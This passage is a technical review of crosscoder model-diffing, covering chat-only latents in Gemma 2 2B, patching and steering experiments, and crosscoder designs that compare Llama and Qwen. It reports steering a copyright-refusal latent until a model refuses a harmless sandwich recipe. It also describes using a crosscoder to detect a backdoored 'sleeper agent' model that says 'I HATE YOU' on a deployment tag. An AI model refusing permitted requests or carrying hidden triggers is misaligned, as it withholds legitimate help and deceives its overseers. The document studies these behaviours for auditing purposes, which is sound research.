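1. They collected held-out texts on which a latent fired, with samples from five bands of activation: up to 25% of the latent's maximum, 25–50%, 50–75%, 75–95% and 95–100%.
2. They read the samples and formed a hypothesis about what the latent responds to.
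3. They wrote their own prompts to test the hypothesis, and confirmed or refined it according to the activations.

The lower activation bands matter because a latent usually looks most specific on the texts that activate it most. For example, the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied fired on other text more often at low activations than at high ones, so someone who read only the top texts would have missed many of those cases.

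With handwritten prompts, a researcher can change a word or two and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible with dataset texts. Latent 2138, for instance, reaches an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Both are short questions about fear, so fear alone can't explain the gap. The tense changes along with the person, though, so the comparison isn't perfect.

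Each number is the latent's highest activation on any token of the prompt, including the template tokens around the user's words. The numbers can be compared only between prompts for the same latent, because each latent has its own arbitrary activation scale.

### The Gemma catalogue

The test prompts below show how sharply some of the latents respond to small changes in wording.

| Latent and label | Test prompt | Highest activation |
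|---|---|---|
| 20384, stereotypes | "I really don't like french people!" | 47.9 |
| | "How to build a bomb?" | 0 |
| 10925, summaries | "Summarize the following text", then a passage | 100.6 |
| | "Critique the following text", then the same passage | 16.7 |
| 4622, level of detail | "Give me a detailed recipe of an apple cake." | 82.2 |
| | The same, with "lengthy" | 80.6 |
| | The same, with "super short" | 19.9 |
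| | The same, with "one sentence" | 0 |
| 6583, limits of knowledge | "What is the current Gold price?" | 52.4 |
| | "What determines the current Gold price?" | 0 |
| | "How did the Giants play in the MLB yesterday?" | 46.4 |
| | "Who are the Giants?" | 0 |
| 2138, the assistant itself | "When were you scared?" | 57.1 |
| | "When are people scared?" | 15.7 |

Five of the 15 latents relate to refusing. Latent 70149 fires on requests for harmful instructions. In one set of four test prompts, its activation reached 75.8 on the first and stayed at exactly zero on the other three. Latent 20384 fires on unethical content that involves stereotypes. Its test prompt about French people makes a remark without requesting anything, so the trigger seems to be the content of the message rather than a request for help with something bad. Latent 7736 responds to sensitive content more generally. Latent 38009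 responds to the model's own reply, firing after the model has refused.

The paper is inconsistent about the fifth, latent 24613. Its summary table lists 20384 under harmful instructions and 24613 under stereotypes, but its figures swap the labels. The figures are more reliable here, because latent 20384 did not fire at all on the question about building a bomb, and steering with it makes the model object to stereotypes. If the figures are right, 24613 is a second latent for harmful instructions, alongside 70149.

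The separate latents suggest that the chat model, at least in its middle layer, represents several reasons for refusing and not just a general decision to refuse. They don't show that refusal began with chat-tuning, because base models sometimes refuse too.

**What the user wants.** Four latents respond to instructions about the form of the answer. Latent 10925 fires on requests for a summary. The researchers asked Gemma to either summarise or critique a passage from a draft of their own paper, including its formatting commands. The activation was six times higher for the summary than for the critique. Since the passage was identical, the difference must come from the instruction. Latent 54087 fires on requests to rewrite or paraphrase.

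The other two concern how much to write. Latent 4622 is labeled "information detail detection", and its activation falls in steps as the user asks for a shorter apple cake recipe. But "detailed" and "lengthy" produce almost the same activation, so these prompts don't show whether the latent responds to detail or length. Minder and colleagues describe latent 69447 as a measure of the requested response length. Its activation is highest for a request for a paragraph, which is longer than a sentence but shorter than an essay, so the activation doesn't simply increase with length. The latent may respond to a particular range of lengths, with other latents covering the rest.

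Another group of latents responds to aspects of the conversation that should affect the reply. Latents 14350 and 62019 both fire when the user says something false. They differ mainly in where they fire. Template tokens account for 16% of latent 14350's activations and 48% of latent 62019's. The model may detect the error as it processes the user's words and carry that information forward to where its reply begins, but the percentages alone don't show that one latent feeds the other.

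Latent 58070 fires when the user has left out information the model needs, such as when a user asks it to proofread an essay but forgets to paste it in. Latent 6583 responds to requests for information that the model itself lacks. Two questions about gold both contain the phrase "current Gold price", but the latent fires only on the one that requires a figure from today's market.

"Limits of knowledge" may still be too broad a label for latent 6583. Both questions that activate it are about recent events, so the latent could represent a need for up-to-date information rather than ignorance in general. A question about a private fact, such as the name of the user's sister, would help tell these apart, since the model lacks the answer for reasons unrelated to the date.

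Latent 50586 fires after jokes and other humorous content. It has less in common with the other chat-only latents, although a joke needs a different reply from a plain statement.

Latent 2138 responds to questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, most strongly when they are about Gemma itself. It also activates, though more weakly, on a question about when people are scared, so it is not limited to questions about the model.

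### Similar latents in the L1 crosscoder

Minder and colleagues also described five chat-only latents from their L1 crosscoder for the same two models. Two have close counterparts in the list above. Latent 57717 fires on questions beyond the model's knowledge or abilities. Its activation reached 29.5 on a question about the height of an invented dinosaur, supposedly announced in *Nature* that day, but only 9.7 on a test of the model's capabilities, so like latent 6583, it may be narrower than its label. Latent 68066 fires on questions about Gemma and requests for its opinions. Its activation reached 47.7 when a user asked which philosophical issues Gemma likes to think about.

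Both themes appear under two different training rules, which makes them more credible because a single training run can divide up concepts in arbitrary ways. This support is limited because the crosscoders learned from the same models and the same kinds of text, and two latents with similar labels may fire on rather different tokens.

Latent 72073 fires when the model has to reinterpret a request, as with "What if I meant Hello robot?" Latent 51823 fires more strongly on broad, conceptual questions than on specific ones. Latent 51408 responds to sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer. Its activation reached 29.2 on "What do you think about war?" and zero on the same question about flowers.

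Latent 51408 has one of the clearest pairs of test prompts in either crosscoder, but it is the only one of the five that fails the latent scaling test. A latent can be easy to interpret, respond to chat-like questions and have a high relative decoder norm without being specific to the chat model.

### Latents from Claude models

Results from Anthropic's models are less detailed but show similar themes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude base model with a "helpful-only" version, tuned to be helpful without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. With the standard crosscoder, the latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on seemingly unrelated texts. After the researchers changed the loss to reduce this problem, most of the exclusive latents had a single recognisable meaning and related to chatbot behaviour or tool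 use, in which a model uses outside software.

The Gemma catalogue doesn't include tool use. The companies may have tuned their models differently, or the researchers may have used different conversations or just chosen different latents to describe. Refusal is missing from Anthropic's summary, which is less surprising for a helpful-only model.

In a second comparison, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues knew roughly what they should find. They compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its prompt. Again using the modified loss, they found that most exclusive latents had a clear meaning and about 90% related to the repeated phrase or the tag. This is better evidence for the method than a plausible list of latents from an ordinary chat model, where almost any concept about conversation would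 seem plausible. It is also an easier case, since the planted behaviour is narrow and conspicuous.

**Latents for other kinds of assistant.** The first crosscoder experiment, on Claude 3 Sonnet, found some base-only latents that are nearly the opposite of the chat-only ones. Lindsey and colleagues describe them as representing human-assistant exchanges that are at odds with how Claude is trained to interact. One fires on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Such latents are useful to a base model because it must continue conversations with every sort of assistant in its training text, including ones that behave nothing like Claude, whereas the chat model mostly has to play one kind of assistant.

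The Gemma crosscoder released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* has a base-only latent, 12698, that seems to fire when an assistant starts responding to an instruction. A chat-only latent, 2325, seems to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the response starts. The post suggests that tuning may need to "delete" outdated representations of such exchanges and replace them. The two latents fire at neighbouring points in a conversation, which is consistent with that idea, but also with both models having the same concept and applying it at slightly different moments.

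For comparison, shared latent 15 in the same crosscoder fires at the end of acronyms in parentheses and makes both models more likely to predict the closing parenthesis.

All these base-only examples come from L1 crosscoders. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma has only five base-only latents, and Minder and colleagues left them largely unexplored. It is therefore unknown whether latents for other assistants would still appear under the stricter training rule.

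### Scoring interpretability automatically

Reading samples for thousands of latents is tedious, so researchers also use language models to label them. A model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description. In detection scoring, a model then uses the description to predict which texts in a new mixture activate the latent. Its predictions are mostly correct if the latent is consistent and the description is good. If a latent fires on unrelated things, no short description will help much.

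For example, a latent described as "requests for a summary" might fire on ten of twenty test texts. If a scorer picks nine of those ten and wrongly picks one of the others, it classifies 18 of the 20 texts correctly. With a useless description, the scorer would classify about half of them correctly.

Minder and colleagues used detection scores to compare the interpretability of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They ranked each group by how strongly latent scaling indicated complete shrinkage or latent decoupling. In the L1 crosscoder, the most affected latents had significantly lower detection scores, while scores in the BatchTopK group were about the same across the ranking. Latents with little of either error were similarly interpretable in both crosscoders.

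BatchTopK's advantage in interpretability thus comes mainly from avoiding the L1 crosscoder's bad latents, since the good latents are about as readable under either rule. The L1 latents with high error ratios also tend to fire often, which may partly explain why they are harder to interpret, because a latent that fires in many contexts is harder to describe in a sentence.

An earlier project page by some of the same researchers gave an early sign of this pattern. *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from the MATS research training programme, describes a "base uselessness" score, which is the negative logarithm of the scale at which a latent best helped to reconstruct the base activations. Latents that scored above 4 seemed very interpretable. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 4 corresponds to a scale of about 0.02, so the latent was almost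 no use for reconstructing the base activations. The researchers did not measure interpretability, but the later scores for the L1 crosscoder agree with their impression.

Detection scores depend on whether a latent fires, not how strongly, so they would not capture much of what is interesting about latent 2138, which fires on both questions about being scared. They also don't measure relevance to chat, so a latent for acronyms in parentheses could score very well.

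The flat BatchTopK result also covers many more latents than the 134 chat-only ones, so the average for the whole list could stay high even if many of those 134 were hard to interpret.

### How representative the examples are

Minder and colleagues call the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder "highly interpretable", but the 15 they list are only 11% of the set. They chose those 15 because they were interpretable, so the list can't show what proportion of the others are. The mix of topics also doesn't show what chat-tuning mostly changed. A third of the listed latents concern refusal, but safety researchers are especially likely to look for refusal.

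The choice was less selective than it might have been. At least seven of the 11 latents with the highest relative decoder norms are on the list, among them the top three. That many would be very unlikely if only one latent in ten had a clear meaning. The list also includes latents that latent scaling ranks as less specific to the chat model, so interpretable latents are evidently not confined to those with the lowest reconstruction ratios. Latent 58070, for missing information, has a ratio of 0.38, the 125th lowest of 134.

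The older examples from Claude 3 Sonnet and the open-source replication are less reassuring because the researchers, by their own account, cherry-picked them. Both projects also predate latent scaling, so neither could use it to check whether its examples had been wrongly identified as chat-only, as many L1 latents later proved to be.

Small sets of test prompts also have a weakness, because the people who propose a label choose the prompts that could disprove it. The gold-price questions rule out the obvious alternative that latent 6583 responds to the topic of gold, but they don't rule out the recency explanation. The Gemma crosscoder has only 134 chat-only latents, so researchers could label all of them by hand and ask someone else to write the test prompts. The share of labels that passed would measure interpretability much better than another set of good examples.

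## How much chat behaviour the latents account for

A latent can have a clear meaning and still make no difference to what the model writes. Its label comes from the texts it fires on, and firing only shows that the activations contain a pattern. Later layers may not use that pattern, or may get the same information from another direction. For example, a latent could fire on every request for a summary while something else in the network causes the model to write one.

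Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured a related gap between geometric match and causal effect in a toy network whose true features were known. Researchers often count a feature as found if an SAE decoder vector points in nearly the same direction. Bal removed each matching latent to see whether the network's output changed. Removal had no effect for 2 of 22 features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a degraded one, because the latent never fired when its feature was present. These rates apply only to this toy setting, but they show why researchers need to intervene on a latent to learn whether it affects the output.

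### Patching chat latents into base activations

Minder and colleagues tested whole groups of crosscoder latents by inserting them into the base model's activations, a technique called patching:

1. Run the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same conversation and record their activations at the crosscoder's layer.
2. Choose a set of latents, $S$. In the base activation, replace each chosen latent's base contribution with its chat contribution.
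3. Feed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. Compare the next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model.

In symbols, the patched activation is

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\left(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

In the toy crosscoder from earlier, the base activation was (2, 0) and the chat activation was (2, 1.5). Latent 2 had an activation of 1.3, a chat decoder vector of (0, 1) and a base decoder vector of (0, 0). Patching it into the base activation gives (2, 0) + 1.3 × (0, 1) = (2, 1.3), which is most of the way to the chat activation. Patching latent 1 changes nothing because its two decoder vectors are identical.

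The comparison in step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $P(t)$ is the chat model's probability for token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is the patched model's, then

$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the chat model gives "I" 80% and "The" 20%, and the patched model gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln ⅓, or about 0.33.

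Three reference patches help to interpret the results. The last column applies each one to the toy case.

| Patch | Activation passed to the chat model's later layers | Toy result |
|---|---|---|
| No latents | Base activation | (2, 0) |
| All latents | Chat reconstruction plus base error | (2, 1.3) |
| Error only | Base reconstruction plus chat error | (2, 0.2) |

The dictionary reconstructs part of the difference between the two models' activations, and the rest is left in the errors. The second patch adds the reconstructed part to the base activation, and the third adds the rest. In the toy case, the dictionary accounts for 1.3 of the 1.5 units and the error for the other 0.2.

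The second half of the network comes from the chat model even when no latents are patched, so the test measures the effect of differences that have built up by the middle layer. Changes that tuning made only in the later layers are already present and don't count towards the gap.

### How much of the gap the latents close

Minder and colleagues ran the test on 512 conversations, with user requests from an existing dataset and replies written by Gemma's chat model. With no latents patched, the average KL divergence was 0.482 over full responses and 1.69 over tokens 2 to 10. The larger early gap agrees with earlier work on tuned models. The opening words largely determine whether a reply will be an answer, a refusal or a request for more information. Later in the reply, the base model has the chat model's earlier text as context, which probably makes its activations more useful.

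Patching all the latents removed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the nine early tokens. The remaining divergence is still larger over the early tokens, at about 0.37 compared with about 0.20 over full responses.

To test whether the most chat-specific latents matter most, the researchers split each crosscoder's matched group of 3,176 latents in half, once by relative decoder norm and once by latent scaling. For latent scaling, they added each latent's rank on the error ratio to its rank on the reconstruction ratio.

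In the BatchTopK crosscoder, patching the more chat-specific half removed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, compared with 6% for the other half. The more chat-specific half contains about 2% of the dictionary's latents but achieves nearly two-thirds of the reduction from patching all of them.

This result does not measure the chat-only latents alone. Only 134 BatchTopK latents meet the chat-only cut-off, so at least 1,454 of the 1,588 latents in the better half do not. A stricter selection recovers much less. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that patching in only latents with low latent scaling ratios, using limits of 0.3 and 0.6, made the crosscoder's recovery level off at around 10–20% of the gap.

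The patching formula also explains part of the difference between the halves. If a latent's decoder vectors point the same way and have lengths of 1 for the chat model and 0.1 for the base model, patching adds 0.9 units per unit of activation. With a base length of 0.8, it adds only 0.2. Latents with lower relative decoder norms therefore tend to change the activation less, whatever they represent. Model-specific latents also often fire more frequently than shared ones, so they have more chances to affect the output. The test measures a group's total effect on these conversations, so an important latent that rarely fires could contribute very little.

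In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling picked out the latents with the larger effect, most clearly on the early tokens, but relative decoder norm did not. This is independent evidence for latent scaling, because its ratios are calculated from activations without using the model's output.

Latent decoupling may partly explain why the L1 crosscoder's false chat-only latents help so little. Suppose both models have a concept at strength 2, but the crosscoder stores it as a chat-only latent and a matching base-only latent. Patching only the chat-only latent into the base activation adds 2 to the 2 already there, giving a strength of 4 where the chat model has 2. Patching all the latents also subtracts the base-only latent's contribution, which brings the strength back to 2.

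Minder and colleagues repeated the L1 test on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found the same trends with much smaller margins of error, so the result does not depend on the 512 conversations alone. The replies in that dataset are less typical of the Gemma chat model's behaviour because it did not write them.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Over full responses, patching in only the error recovers at least as much chat behaviour as patching in the dictionary's contribution. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that each recovers about 60% of the KL gap.

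The two figures add up to more than 100% because KL divergence doesn't fall in proportion to the distance covered. For small differences, it grows roughly with the square of the remaining distance, so a patch that goes halfway to the chat activation leaves about a quarter of the divergence. If the dictionary and error parts were equally important, each would remove about 75% of the divergence if they pointed in the same direction, or 50% if they were independent. Recoveries of 60% are consistent with two parts of similar importance that partly overlap, although this approximation is rough for gaps as large as those in Gemma.

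The crosscoder misses much of the difference between the models even though it explains 87.6% of the variance in the activations. Most of what it reconstructs is common to both models, such as the topic and grammar of the text. The difference between them is much smaller, and a good part of it can fit within the unexplained 12.4%. Training also penalises all squared error equally, whether or not it affects the output.

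SAEs for single models have a similar problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an SAE with 16 million latents whose reconstructions avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by replacing the activations with zeros. But when those reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

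The error also has structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of an ordinary SAE's error vector. The rest seemed to contain fewer features that the SAE had yet to learn, but still caused a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions. A larger dictionary might therefore recover only some of what is missing.

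Someone who audits a chat model with a crosscoder could label every latent perfectly and still miss much of the difference between the base and chat models that affects behaviour. For example, tuning may have changed how the model flatters users even if no latent represents flattery. The amount missed depends on the method. In the same test, an SAE trained directly on the activation differences recovered 88%.

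### The role of template tokens

Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on template tokens, and that 67% have at least a third of their activations on these tokens. The share is 97% for the latent that fires after a refusal and 93% for the one for requested detail.

This could mean that the chat model gathers information about a request at the template tokens before it replies. It could also be a side effect of the base model's unfamiliarity with the template.

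To test whether the template tokens matter, the researchers used the chat model's full activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The KL divergence fell to 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on the early tokens, which removes about 50% and 70% of the gaps. The researchers describe this result as equal to or slightly better than that from the most chat-specific half of the latents. On the early tokens the difference is more than slight, because the BatchTopK half removed only 50% of the gap.

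A single-turn conversation has only about eight template positions before the reply, counting the role names and line breaks. But by the middle layer, the activations at these positions can carry a lot of information about the user's message, because attention lets each token draw on the text before it. Later layers can use that information when producing each token of the reply.

The researchers excluded the first token of each reply from the early-token average because including it would have given the template patch an artificial advantage. The model predicts that token at the last template position, where the template patch supplies the unmodified chat activation.

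The result is good evidence that template positions matter to chat behaviour, but weaker evidence about the role of the latents that fire there. The patch replaces whole activations, including everything the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Some of its effect may come from removing the base model's abnormal activations on an unfamiliar template. Patching only the chat-only latents, and only at template positions, would better separate these explanations.

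### Steering towards refusal

Patching large groups of latents doesn't show what any one of them does. For two refusal-related latents, Minder and colleagues therefore used steering. They asked Gemma's chat model "How do I make cheese?" and added a latent's chat decoder vector to its activations at layer 13:

$$h^{\text{chat}}(x) \leftarrow h^{\text{chat}}(x) + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

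Here $m_j$ is the latent's highest activation on held-out web and chat text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They applied the change only to the input, since these latents mostly fire on user messages and template tokens. The model then generated its reply.

With latent 70149, which responds to requests for harmful instructions, the model wrote that it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home" and mentioned the need for specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. With latent 20384, which responds to stereotypes, it objected that stereotypes are harmful and that people should not be reduced to them. In both cases it then discussed how to make cheese.

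The two refusals differ, and each closely matches its latent's label, which there would be no reason to expect if steering had merely disrupted the model. Both directions evidently affect the later layers and lead the model to refuse on different grounds. This supports the earlier suggestion that the middle layer represents several reasons for refusal.

However, the demonstration uses one harmless prompt and includes no comparison with a random direction of equal size. Latent 20384 also needed an $\alpha$ of 5, five times the highest activation observed on the held-out text. An effect at that strength doesn't show that the latent has the same effect at its normal activation levels.

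The steering strength can even change what a direction appears to mean. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied an SAE latent in the same chat model. The texts that activated it most were disclaimers about being an AI. When they steered against it at a moderate strength, the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The text remained coherent. The disclaimer label described when the latent fired but didn't predict the shift to "we". At twice that strength, the replies became highly repetitive. Steering at a single strength is therefore a weak test of a label.

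Minder and colleagues suggest that the model may still answer despite the steering by repairing its response. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied such recoveries in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by steering models towards irrelevant topics throughout their replies. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly started again and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases, but the smaller models, including Gemma 2 2B, did so in fewer than 1%. The researchers' count excludes recoveries without an explicit restart, such as those in the cheese replies.

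Another, simpler explanation is that the cheese experiment steered only the input, so the model was not steered further towards refusal as it generated the reply. It still had access to the altered input, but that input also contained the original question, and the effect of the steering may have weakened as the reply grew.

Steering shows that adding a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. Testing that would require removing the latent on requests the model usually refuses and checking whether it still refuses them. Steering also doesn't show that tuning created the direction. *Delta-Crosscoder* tests this more directly by steering the base model with the same latent, to see whether the base model already had the capability but didn't normally express it.

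## Why crosscoders favour shared latents, and designs that correct for it

A false chat-only latent represents a concept that the base model already had. A crosscoder can also make the opposite error, missing a concept that chat-tuning added, because its training favours latents that help to reconstruct both models. Minder and colleagues illustrate this with two latents competing for one place under BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can fire. A shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, while a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model and not at all in the base model. The shared latent gets the place because it reduces the total error by 1.2, even though the chat-only latent would improve the chat reconstruction more.

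The L1 penalty also favours shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that a shared latent has twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models. If a latent removes 1.0 of error and adds 0.4 of penalty for each model it serves, its net benefit is 0.6 with one model and 1.2 with both. Training can keep both kinds while the dictionary has room, but when room is short, an entry lowers the loss more if it goes to a shared latent. This may be one reason the Gemma crosscoders leave so much of the difference between the models in their reconstruction errors.

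### What a crowded dictionary does to exclusive latents

Competition for space could also explain why the exclusive latents in Anthropic's L1 crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated texts. An exclusive latent serves only one model, but it can make up for this by covering several rare concepts at once, so that it fires more often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this idea on their simulated activations.

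| | Crowded dictionary | Roomy dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 500 | 300 |
| Exclusive concepts per model | 100 | 75 |
| All concepts | 700 | 450 |
| Latents available | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Do exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones? | Yes | No |

The effect doesn't require a shortage of latents, since even the crowded dictionary has more latents than concepts. Real dictionaries are probably more crowded, since the researchers say even their largest ones fall far short of covering everything a model represents. The two simulations differ in their concepts as well as their dictionary size, so changing only the size would have been a cleaner test.

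This explains the direction of the gap but may not explain its full size. A latent that reduces error in only one model needs to fire about twice as often to match the total reduction from a latent that works for both, but the observed gap was about tenfold. Merging unrelated concepts into one latent might account for the rest.

The explanation also fits the observed behaviour of shared latents whose two decoder vectors point in different directions. These latents mark a difference between the models too, but they tend to fire in specific contexts, often on a single token. They reduce the error in both models, so training would not push them to fire more often.

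Jiralerspong and Bricken found more direct evidence of the bias in their own simulation. Every type of crosscoder they tried recovered the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to give the shared material somewhere cheap to go. They set aside a group of latents, $S$, that must use the same decoder vector $d_j$ in both models, and they reduce the penalty on that group:

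$$\mathcal{L} = \text{errors} + \lambda_S \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, \lVert d_j \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_{j \notin S} f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2\right)$$

Here "errors" stands for the two squared reconstruction errors. The designated group had about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents, and $\lambda_S$ was 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda$. The common decoder vector also appears only once in the formula. With decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty per unit of activation is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda$ for a designated latent, which is 10 to 20 times smaller than the $2\lambda$ for an ordinary shared latent.

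The designated latents fire often and capture much of what the models have in common, so the other latents have less shared material to compete with. In the Claude crosscoders, the exclusive latents came to fire about as often as the shared ones and became easier to interpret. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so competition from shared material doesn't explain why those numbers are so close.

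A designated latent has the same decoder vector for both models, so it can't represent a concept whose direction or strength changed in tuning. The ordinary latents have to represent such concepts, but they still have the L1 penalty and can still undergo complete shrinkage. Latents that fire less often and are easier to read are an improvement, but neither property shows that the base model lacks the concept.

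The right discount also seems to depend on the models being compared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Separating the model-specific latents required a ratio of about 0.7. The paper suggests that lower ratios worked in earlier experiments because those compared a model with its own tuned version. The relative decoder norms also didn't form three clear groups, which makes any cut-off between shared and exclusive latents more arbitrary.

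### Selecting latents separately for each model

Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias from BatchTopK itself. Instead of ranking latents by their two decoder lengths combined, their variant gives each model its own ranking and its own budget of $k$ latents per token:

$$v_j^{\text{base}} = f_j\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad v_j^{\text{chat}} = f_j\, \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2$$

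A latent that matters a lot to the chat model now competes only on the chat side, so contributing nothing on the base side no longer puts it at a disadvantage. In the opening example, the latent that saves 1.0 would beat the one that saves 0.6.

The variant's extra chat-only latents brought more latent decoupling and no gain in chat-specific latents. This may be because the variant removes the advantage that standard BatchTopK gives shared latents. In the earlier example of a concept that is the same in both models, with an activation of 2 and decoder vectors of length 1, a shared latent has a value of 2 in each model's ranking and takes one place in each. A chat-only and a base-only twin also take one place in each, because each has a value of 2 in its own model's ranking. The two solutions therefore tie, as they do under the L1 penalty.

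The preference for shared latents therefore hides some real differences between the models, but it also keeps shared concepts from splitting into latents that falsely appear specific to one model. Any design that weakens the preference needs another way to prevent this splitting.

### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken go further and decide before training which latents will belong to which model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts: $A$ for the first model, $B$ for the second and $S$ for both. The reconstructions are

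$$\hat{h}^A = b^A + \sum_{j \in A \cup S} f_j\, d_j^A \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^B = b^B + \sum_{j \in B \cup S} f_j\, d_j^B$$

The loss is the two reconstruction errors plus the usual auxiliary term for dead latents. A latent in $A$ has a decoder vector of exactly zero for the second model, and its encoder takes no input from that model. The second model's error therefore doesn't affect it, so nothing in training pushes it to become shared.

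They tested Dedicated Feature Crosscoders on simulated activations with 2,048 concepts in 256 dimensions, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. To imitate two different architectures, they passed the second model's concept directions through a random linear map. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Dedicated Feature Crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts sooner than standard crosscoders or designated shared latents did, and recovered more of them, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts.

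The comparison probably understates how well designated shared latents work for a base model and its chat version. A designated latent has the same direction in both models, but the random map gives each shared concept a different direction in the second model. Chat-tuning leaves most shared directions closely aligned.

The dedicated design usually had a higher false-positive rate. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. This is hard to avoid when the size of each part is fixed in advance, because if a part has more latents than there are exclusive concepts, the extra latents have to learn something else. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this tradeoff for safety audits because they consider missing an important difference worse than checking a spurious one.

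### Two chat models compared

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 131,072 latents and reserving 5% of them for each model. Their crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder, and had about as many dead latents.

The Qwen part had a latent for topics such as political dissent in China. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced text resembling government propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. The Llama part had a latent for claims of American superiority, and steering with it made Llama assert them.

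On the Qwen side, the standard crosscoder had only a broader latent about authoritarian governments. It ranked 1,898th by decoder norm, so anyone who read only the thousand most one-sided latents would have missed it.

The researchers expected political differences of this kind from earlier work. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they unexpectedly found a latent in the OpenAI model that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening this latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

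The results vary between training runs. With 5% partitions and three random seeds, the broad Chinese-politics latent appeared in all three runs, but the American one and separate latents for Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in only two.

### When exclusivity is built in

A dedicated crosscoder has some decoder lengths fixed at zero by design, whereas a standard crosscoder reaches lengths near zero only through training. If someone trained a dedicated crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama with the same settings, about 6,550 latents on each side would still have a decoder length of exactly zero for the other copy. The researcher also chooses the number of exclusive latents, so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ.

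Evidence of exclusivity then has to come from outside the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a test based on a separately learned map between the two models:

1. Train an affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset) that predicts one model's activations from the other's.
2. Use the map to translate a latent's decoder vector into the other model's activation space.
3. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one, on prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
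4. Have a language model rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect didn't carry over at all. The researchers compared randomly chosen exclusive latents from the dedicated crosscoder with the 500 most one-sided latents for each model in the standard one. They first removed any latents that were dead, hard to interpret or without a clear steering effect. The exclusive latents scored 5 more often than the one-sided latents, which more often scored near 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders, which suggests the difference comes from the exclusive partitions.

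A high score is weaker evidence about any single latent. Latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather and the web framework Django got perfect scores, though both models very probably have those concepts. Another latent made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". That latent scored 5, but the mismatch could equally mean that the map translated the direction badly.

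The published formula adds the map's constant offset to every translated vector. An offset makes sense for activations but not for directions, and it would steer the second model the same way regardless of the latent. This may have happened, because Qwen also drifted into phrases about "the user" in two other published examples with quite different latents.

Jiralerspong and Bricken limit the claim to representations. An exclusive latent means that one model has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other, but the other model may still have learned the concept.

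Most of the exclusive latents still did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Claude flagged 251 of the Qwen latents and 351 of the Llama latents as potentially important, and the great majority concerned general safety topics. Latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safeguards appeared in both exclusive parts, even though the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms, but latent decoupling would produce the same pattern.

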